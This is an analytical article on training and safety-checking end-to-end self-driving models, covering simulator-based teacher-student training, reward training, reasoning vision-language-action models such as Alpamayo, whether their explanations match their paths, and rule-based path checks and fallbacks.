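GIGAFLOW simulates driving about 360,000 times faster than real time on eight GPUs, summed over all its vehicles, because it calculates positions without rendering images. An end-to-end policy needs camera images, so its simulator has to render them. *OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) reports that running 32 scenes of 20 seconds each in AlpaSim took 524 seconds on eight newer GPUs, which is only slightly faster than real time.

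Researchers have applied reinforcement learning directly to images from reconstructed scenes, for example in RAD (2025). Da Col and colleagues write that nobody has yet done this on the scale needed for superhuman driving. They propose first training a "teacher" policy that takes little compute to train. It receives the true positions of lanes and vehicles and learns by reward in a simulator without images. The camera-based "student" then drives in AlpaSim and learns through DAgger, copying the path that the teacher computes from each position the student reaches.

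In a test without images, both methods started from the same policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning needed 6.2 million nine-second runs to reach 95% of the teacher's score, while OPTED needed 6,800. At the speed of the AlpaSim runs, ordinary reinforcement learning would take roughly a year and a half of computing and OPTED would take 14 hours, although a policy that uses cameras might need a different number of runs.

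Da Col and colleagues compared ways of fine-tuning two camera-based models on the same 1,669 scenes. The scores, out of 100, are from 441 other scenes in AlpaSim.

| | LTFv6 | VaVAM |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 26.5 | 3.9 |
| Copying the recorded drives | 12.8 | 25.2 |
| Steering back to the recorded drive (from RoaD) | 32.9 | 30.7 |
| OPTED | 41.8 | 37.1 |

Training LTFv6 to copy more human driving halved its score, even though it cut the model's open-loop error in these scenes from 4.34 metres to 0.60. The third row is only a partial test of RoaD, another method for training a model on its own drives. RoaD normally has the model produce several plans, carries out the one closest to the human's path, and trains on the result. These two models produce a single plan, so Da Col and colleagues could use only the part of RoaD that guides a straying car back.

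OPTED also raised the share of scenes in which LTFv6 caused a collision, from 10% to 23%. Da Col and colleagues attribute this to the fact that each run ends at the first failure, and the retrained car drove further before failing. That is plausible, since the car left the road much less often, but it means the retrained model mostly reached new problems instead of solving all the old ones. The teacher's paths scored only 64.8, which limits what a student can learn by copying them.

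Some of the remaining failures arose when the plan was converted into steering. VaVAM doesn't receive the car's speed, and on fast roads it often planned a path that was too slow. Following that path required sudden braking, which the simulator's controller turned into a swerve. Limiting the combined braking and steering force raised the OPTED version's score from 37.1 to 50.6 without retraining.

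*DriveZero* avoids rendering. Its teacher practised in up to 196,608 simulated worlds on 96 GPUs for about 21 hours, starting from random weights. On a set of hard nuPlan scenes with reacting traffic, the teacher scored 89.2, compared with 75.2 for PDM-Closed. The student then learned to copy the teacher's paths from about 100,000 recorded moments that had camera images. Given a different destination in the same scene, the teacher could also produce correct paths that no human had driven.

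With extra simulated scenes, the student scored 95.3 on NAVSIM, above the human drivers' 94.8. It scored higher because it covered more ground, while the humans did better at avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The student also has an advantage on this test because it chooses among 64 candidate paths using a network trained on the components of NAVSIM's score. On HUGSIM, where it had to drive and had no special training, it scored 46.6 out of 100. A student that copies a teacher from recorded positions doesn't practise correcting its own errors, even if the teacher practised this a lot.

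Two other projects make training less demanding. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes self-play with simple rendered images, and uses DAgger because reinforcement learning would need billions of steps. *Lao Siji* adds penalties to the training loss when a planned path comes within 30 centimetres of a road edge or of another road user in its way. The model can then learn from positions where there is no correct path to copy.

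### Rewarding a plan without driving it

Developers can also use rewards without a driving simulator. The model produces several plans for one recorded moment, a program scores them, and training makes the plans that score above the group's average more likely. According to Gao and colleagues, most reward training of end-to-end models, including that of NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1*, still starts from recorded positions. This takes little computing power, but the model never has to plan from the situations its own plans would lead to.

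That hasn't prevented good closed-loop results. In the tests by Da Col and colleagues, the later Alpamayo 1.5 scored 55.2, well above both OPTED students. But it is a much larger network trained on more data, and it took 0.94 seconds to produce each plan on a powerful GPU, while the simulator required ten plans a second.

Waymo's long-tail challenge offers some evidence that the choice of reward matters. Poutine and AutoVLA are both built on the language model Qwen2.5, and both write out their reasoning before they plan. Poutine's developers used the rater score as the reward, and their model scored 7.986 out of 10. AutoVLA's developers rewarded plans that stayed close to the recorded path, and their model scored 7.556. Xu and colleagues report that reward training helped both models, but Poutine much more, and they attribute the difference mainly to the reward. A distance reward penalises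 even a safe plan if it differs from the human driver's.

The gap of 0.43 points can't all be due to the reward. Both models trained on Waymo's long-tail data, but Poutine also trained on the CoVLA dataset, and AutoVLA on nuPlan and nuScenes. The two teams also wrote their reasoning examples differently. HMVLM, a third model based on Qwen2.5, scored higher than AutoVLA, at 7.736, with no reward training. A fair test would train one model twice on the same data, changing only the reward.

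Poutine also had an advantage because it trained on the measure the challenge used to rank it. Yet in the danger check by Sun and colleagues, a reconstruction of Poutine added threats more often than VMA or RAP did. Reward training can raise the rater score, but a high score is weak evidence that the plans are safe.

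## Reasoning models and explicit rules

Practice in a simulator teaches a policy only about situations the simulator can produce. A person who has never driven into a flood still knows that water can be deep. Developers have tried to give cars this kind of outside knowledge by building driving systems on models already trained on text and images. They also write engineers' knowledge into rules that the car applies before it acts.

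### From images to words to a path

A vision-language-action model starts as a language model that also accepts images. Its training material covers floods, road crews and mattresses, mostly in contexts unrelated to driving. Developers then train it to output a path, often after a sentence or two about what the car should do and why. Examples include Poutine, AutoVLA and NVIDIA's Alpamayo family, which began with *Alpamayo-R1* and is probably the best documented.

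NVIDIA built Alpamayo-R1 on Cosmos-Reason, a model it had trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about images and video of the physical world. The main experiments used two front cameras and the car's recent motion. Software turns each image into tokens, units of data that the language model processes like pieces of words. The model then writes its reasoning one token at a time.

A smaller network, called the action expert, produces the path. It outputs an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second over about six seconds, and simple equations of motion convert these into positions. At 10 metres per second, a curvature of 0.05 per metre turns the car about 3 degrees in a tenth of a second.

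The action expert learns by removing noise, through a method called flow matching. Let $a$ be the recorded accelerations and curvatures, and $\varepsilon$ a set of random numbers of the same length. Training mixes the two in varying proportions:

$$a_t = t\,a + (1-t)\,\varepsilon$$

The network takes the mixture $a_t$ as input and learns to predict $a-\varepsilon$, the direction from the noise to the recorded driving. In the car, it starts from pure noise ($t=0$) and takes five or ten small steps in the direction it predicts. Different noise leads to different paths, so the model can generate a path to the left or to the right of an obstacle, where a network trained to output one average path might steer between the two, toward the obstacle.

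### Teaching a model to give reasons

Driving logs contain no explanations, so NVIDIA had to add them. Explanations in older datasets often gave vague advice, such as to be cautious, or mentioned later events because the labeller had watched the whole clip. For NVIDIA's dataset, people and AI models labelled 700,000 clips under stricter rules. They found the moment of a decision and chose at most one speed decision and one steering decision from a list of 15. They could name only causes already visible at that moment.

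The model first learned to imitate these explanations along with the recorded paths. NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning with up to three rewards: one for reasoning that another AI model graded highly, one for a path that matched the reasoning, and one for a safe, smooth path close to the human driver's. The table shows how a small version of the model changed as NVIDIA added each reward.

| Training | Reasoning grade (out of 5) | Path matches reasoning | Close encounters |
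|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| Reward for matching added | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| Reward for the path added | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

When the model was rewarded only for its reasoning, its explanations improved, but its paths matched them less often. A developer who judged the model by its explanations would have wrongly concluded that it was improving in every respect.

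### Results on rare scenes

On a set of difficult recorded scenes, the small model had an average path error of 0.868 metres, compared with 0.994 for the same model trained without explanations, which NVIDIA describes as a 12% improvement. However, each model produced six paths per scene, and the test counted only the one closest to the recorded path. A real car has to choose a path without a recording to compare it with. A version that named its manoeuvres but gave no causes had an error of 0.928 metres, so about half of the gain didn't depend on explaining causes.

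NVIDIA also tested the model in closed loop, in 75 difficult AlpaSim scenes. With reasoning, the car left the road in 11% of runs, down from 17%, a difference of four or five scenes. NVIDIA also reports a 25% reduction in close encounters, but the rate fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of less than one scene. The average distance between incidents rose from 0.38 to 0.50 kilometres. Excluding close encounters that weren't the car's fault, the distance was almost the same with and without reasoning, at 0.87 and 0.86 kilometres.

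Wagner and colleagues tested the later Alpamayo models on KITScenes LongTail, their dataset of a thousand unusual scenes, including road closures, accidents, construction zones and bad weather. They compared each plan with several reference paths. A plan scores 10 points if it resembles the expert driver's, 7 if it makes a suitable manoeuvre at the wrong speed, 4 if it is safe but ignores the instruction, 1 if it leaves the road and 0 if it ends in a crash. Uncomfortable driving can lower the score by up to two points.

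Alpamayo 2 and Alpamayo 1.5 averaged 5.06 and 4.69, while UniAD, which doesn't reason in words, averaged 3.29. Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenes. Their results only partly support this, because AutoVLA also reasons in words but scored 3.13, below UniAD. The models also differ in size and training data. Alpamayo-R1's developers had 80,000 hours of driving data available, which could explain much of the Alpamayo models' lead.

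Models also failed often in other closed-loop tests. *DriveFoundry* (2026) describes a model from Xiaomi that had fewer close encounters and road departures than Alpamayo 1.5 or 2 but still left the road in 9.8% of runs. In the turning tests by Gao and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 stalled on 30% of the HUGSIM turns, so reasoning in words doesn't prevent a car from getting stuck.

### Does the path follow the words?

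Wagner and colleagues measured how often a model's path departs from its written reasoning by extracting four steering and acceleration actions from each explanation and comparing them with the actions in the planned path. For Alpamayo 2, 56% of the actions matched on average, and all four matched in 14% of scenes. Matching all four is a demanding standard, because if each action matched independently 56% of the time, all four would match in about 10% of scenes.

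The results still look poor compared with the 85% agreement that NVIDIA measured. According to *VLADriveBench* (2026), Alpamayo 1.5 was also trained with reinforcement learning to align its reasoning with its actions, but all four actions matched in only 16% of scenes. NVIDIA used scenes from its own dataset and measured agreement using the same kind of check that it had used as a reward. The model may have learned to keep its reasoning and actions consistent mainly in familiar situations.

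When a model's written actions disagreed with its path, the written actions were better for most models, but not for the Alpamayo models. Wagner and colleagues converted the written actions into a path with a simple motion model. This raised AutoVLA's score from 3.13 to 3.90 and lowered Alpamayo 2's from 5.06 to 4.69. Even the expert driver's actions scored only 5.93 after the same conversion, probably because an instruction like "slow down and steer left" doesn't specify how much to do either.

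Hiding the reasoning text from the action expert, the part of the network that produces the path, did not make the Alpamayo models perform worse. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 4.81 without access to its reasoning and 4.69 with it. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert can plan without the text because it can draw on everything the language model has processed, including the images.

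This doesn't contradict NVIDIA's finding that explanations help, because NVIDIA compared models trained with and without them. Training on explanations may help the network pick out the relevant parts of a scene, even if the explanations it later writes don't affect its driving. If so, a company could train a model with explanations and not have it generate them on the road. But the tests by Wagner and colleagues were open-loop, so this evidence alone doesn't justify removing the reasoning from a car.

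### Delay and confident mistakes

Generating text slows planning. Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds per plan on a powerful graphics processor, compared with 29 for a version that produced only a path. It used the extra 70 milliseconds to generate about 40 tokens of text. This delay is tolerable, since a car at 65 miles per hour travels two metres in that time.

The released models are much slower. *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the released Alpamayo-R1 has about 11 billion parameters, uses nearly 24 gigabytes of memory and spends 78.5% of its running time generating tokens. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) also identifies reasoning as the main bottleneck. Alpamayo 1.5 needed 0.94 seconds per plan in the OPTED study, during which a car at freeway speed would travel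 27 metres.

One way around this is to have a large model analyze the scene slowly while a small one drives. *HERMES* (Tang, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model in the cloud writes notes about hazards and how risky the scene is. A small planner combines these notes with camera images and plans in real time. In the experiments, however, the large model had written all the notes in advance, so the results don't show how the car would drive if the notes arrived late or if it lost its mobile signal.

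A wrong explanation can also sound as certain as a right one. In one of NVIDIA's examples, as the vehicle approached a construction site, the model generated an explanation that traffic was moving smoothly and that the vehicle wasn't reacting to any obstacles. After reinforcement learning, the explanation included the cones, and the vehicle steered around the barriers. Neither a person nor a monitoring program could have detected the danger from the first explanation alone, so a monitor needs its own information about the scene.

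*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) teaches a driving model to reason using explanations drawn from three rule-based planners. It runs the planners in simulation and records the calculations behind their decisions, so each explanation gives the real cause of the path it accompanies. However, the trained model could still learn to choose paths without using the explanations it generates, and the training explanations cover only situations that the rules can handle.

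### Checking a path before the car follows it

Engineers can also keep the rules outside the network and use them to check its output. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) argues that end-to-end models can be "surprisingly brittle" in common situations that people and even rule-based systems handle easily. It examines DiffusionDrive, a planner that averaged a respectable 88.1 out of 100 on NAVSIM but scored zero in 653 of 12,146 scenes (5.4%) for failures such as hitting something or leaving the road.

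Sural and Rajkumar added training penalties for leaving the road, getting too close to other road users and driving jerkily. They also added software that checks the planner's output. It takes the planner's top-ranked path and makes variations with slightly different speeds, directions and sideways positions. It then adds the second- and third-ranked paths, scores all of them against a map and the predicted positions of other road users, and picks the safest.

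Together, these changes reduced the zero scores from 653 to 340. Most of the improvement came from staying on the road more often. Those failures fell from 448 to 154, while the collision score barely changed. This matters for construction zones because the check uses the map to determine where the road is. It also assumes that the car knows its position to within a fraction of a lane. The variations shift the path by less than a metre, so they can't move a car out of a closed lane unless one of the planner's other choices already does.

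*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a check with a more capable fallback:

1. A learned planner proposes one or more paths.
2. Separate perception software builds its own description of the scene, for example by looking for objects that appear in the lidar data but not in the camera images.
3. A rule-based program scores each path for collisions, staying on the road, progress and similar criteria, and rejects any below a fixed threshold.
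4. The car follows the best path that passes.
5. If none passes, a vision-language model picks a recovery manoeuvre, such as braking, creeping forward, going round or reversing. Ordinary geometry turns it into a path, which has to pass the same check.

If the path fails, the program reports which criteria the path violated, and the vision-language model tries again. This slow model runs only when the planner produces no acceptable path, so it doesn't delay ordinary driving.

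The system improved three planners on Fail2Drive, a set of unusual situations in CARLA, without retraining any of them. Collisions with pedestrians and animals almost disappeared. But the system also used newly trained detectors for pedestrians and fixed obstacles, so better perception probably accounts for part of the gain. In some cases, the car stopped instead of colliding because the system found no manoeuvre that passed.

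### What a formal rule guarantees

Some checks come with a mathematical proof. In 2017, researchers at Mobileye published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that includes a minimum following distance:

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\max}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a_{\max})^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes at $b_{\max}$ while the rear car accelerates at $a_{\max}$ for a response time $\rho$ and then brakes at only $b_{\min}$. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

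Suppose both cars are travelling at 29 metres per second, the response time is half a second, $a_{\max}$ is 2 metres per second squared, $b_{\min}$ is 4 and $b_{\max}$ is 8. The minimum distance is then about 75 metres. If the rear car can also reliably brake at 8, the distance falls to 18 metres. In busy traffic, other drivers would keep pulling into a 75-metre gap, but a car following at 18 metres might hit the car ahead if its own brakes performed worse than expected.

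The proof holds only if its assumptions are true and the car measures speeds and distances correctly. The following-distance rule also does not stop a car from driving into an empty closed lane, because there is no vehicle ahead to keep away from.

### When the right path breaks the rule

A car might come to a two-way road with a solid center line where a crew has closed its side. Cones lead across the line into the opposite lane, where a worker is holding back oncoming traffic. The car's check has four rules: don't hit anything, stay on the mapped road, don't cross a solid line, and don't drive in a lane meant for oncoming traffic. The planner generates three paths.

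- Following the cones breaks two of the rules, so the check rejects the correct path.
- Stopping before the cones passes, although the car then blocks the road.
- Driving through a gap in the cones into an empty part of the work area also passes. It hits nothing, stays in the mapped lane and crosses no line.

If the software prefers progress among the paths that pass, the check will send the car into the work area.

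The engineers could add an exception that lets the car cross a solid line where cones direct traffic across it. The check would then have to recognise that layout, which may be what the planner failed to do. If the exception is too loose, a few stray cones could send the car into oncoming traffic.

They could rank the rules instead, so that avoiding people matters more than obeying cones, and obeying cones matters more than obeying lane markings. NVIDIA's list of driving decisions allows some flexibility with lane markings, since it includes briefly crossing a lane line to get round a hazard. But a ranking can also be wrong, as it was before Waymo's school-bus recall.

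*TrafficSignBench* (2026) points out that filtering a network's paths adds computation, and that violations are harder to detect and correct when the situation differs from the training data. Such checks therefore work best against clear physical errors, like a path that runs into a wall, and worst when it is hard to tell which rule applies.

### Stopping, staying away and asking for help

When a check rejects a plan, the car needs another one. The simplest fallback is to stop, but even rare errors can cause many needless stops. If a check wrongly rejects one good plan in 100,000 and the car makes ten plans a second, a false alarm will occur roughly every three hours. On a quiet street, the car can brake gently and carry on, but stopping on a freeway could cause the crash that the check was meant to prevent.

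Companies can also avoid situations that their cars handle badly by limiting service to certain roads, speeds and weather, and they can tighten these limits within hours. Keeping Waymo's cars off freeways prevents them from entering closed freeway lanes, but they can still encounter closed lanes on city streets.

A robotaxi can get help from a person in the situations that remain. Waymo has described a service in which the car sends a question and live video to a remote worker, who can answer it or suggest a path. The car's software keeps driving and can reject the suggestion. This works well for a car waiting behind a badly parked lorry. It is much less useful at speed, because a car at 65 miles per hour travels 290 metres during a ten-second wait for an answer.

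A car that misreads a row of cones with high confidence won't request help, and sometimes many cars request help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars held up traffic at dark traffic lights. The company said its cars could treat such junctions as four-way stops, but some had requested confirmation first, and the surge of requests had caused delays.

### Twenty-eight kinds of event

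The rule-based planner beat learned ones on nuPlan in 2023, and a 2026 comparison on NavSafe-∞, a closed-loop benchmark with realistic images, had a similar result. According to *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026), the benchmark contains 280 scenarios based on real driving logs, covering 28 categories of safety-relevant event. Gao and colleagues report that a rule-based planner succeeded in 81% of cases and the best of 20 learned policies in 62%.

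With 280 scenarios, a gap of 19 points is too large to be chance, but it may not be entirely due to planning. According to *Argus* (2026), policies in this benchmark receive camera images, the car's own motion, a driving command and the next waypoint, but no map and no positions of other road users. A conventional rule-based planner can't drive from images alone, so this one presumably received the true positions. If so, the learned policies had to interpret the images as well as plan, and some of the gap comes from imperfect perception.

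The result still counts against the idea that learned driving has made rules obsolete. Many of the learned policies must have done worse than 62%, since that was the best of 20. ReCogDrive-IL, one of the weaker planners, succeeded in 29.4% of cases, and adding a learned component to judge its paths raised this only to 31.1%. The same method helped Alpamayo 1.5 stay on the road in AlpaSim, but collisions rose slightly. *AutoAgent0*, which uses explicit checks, improved every planner it was tried with on NavSafe-∞ and helped the weaker ones most, though it reduced comfort somewhat.

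The rules also failed in nearly one case in five. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, but some other rule-based planners can. *RAD-LAD* (2026) describes one that replans its route and performs significantly better. Rule-based planners can therefore still improve, but only as engineers work out what they lack.

### The developers' dispute

Waymo argues that a pure end-to-end system can quickly produce a good demonstration but is not enough for driving without a person at the wheel. Waymo says its own software uses large learned models in three parts. One combines the sensor data quickly, another uses a vision-language model based on Google's Gemini to interpret complicated scenes, and a third predicts other road users' movements and generates paths. The whole system can be trained together, but it also produces an explicit description of objects and roads, and a separate layer on the car checks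 the planned path. Waymo says this structure makes it easier to verify decisions on the road and to run large-scale simulations.

Waymo has also explored a less structured design. The *HERMES* paper by Tang and colleagues describes EMMA, a Waymo research model built on Gemini that represents its inputs and outputs, including paths and object positions, as text.

Mobileye objects that a network trained to imitate the most likely human action can't distinguish common but wrong actions from rare but right ones. Many drivers roll through stop signs, for example, so the network will too unless engineers intervene. Mobileye also argues that a network shouldn't have to learn from examples how to solve subproblems that have exact solutions, just as a language model does arithmetic better with a calculator. It prefers several specialised components constrained by formal safety rules.

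Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy replies that human judgement is too subtle to write down. If a large puddle covers the car's lane and the oncoming lane is empty, a person weighs the discomfort of driving through the puddle against the small risk of using the oncoming lane, and nobody can write a rule for every such choice. He also objects that separating perception from planning loses detail, such as whether a flock of birds is about to cross the road or will stay beside it.

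Wayve's case is more about expansion. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, argues that hand-written rules and detailed maps limit a system to the places engineers prepared them for, whereas a learned system can apply its training in new cities and different cars.

These positions are closer than they sound. Waymo trains its parts together, and Tesla's network learns to predict objects and lanes as well as controls. The companies disagree more sharply about whether engineers' code should be able to overrule a learned path. Elluswamy's puddle example is a good argument against a rigid ban on crossing the line, but it doesn't justify removing a check for walls and pedestrians. Mobileye's argument is strongest for rules that people often break, such as stopping fully at a stop sign. It is weaker for closed lanes, where most human drivers follow the cones correctly and engineers still have to define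 what counts as a closure.
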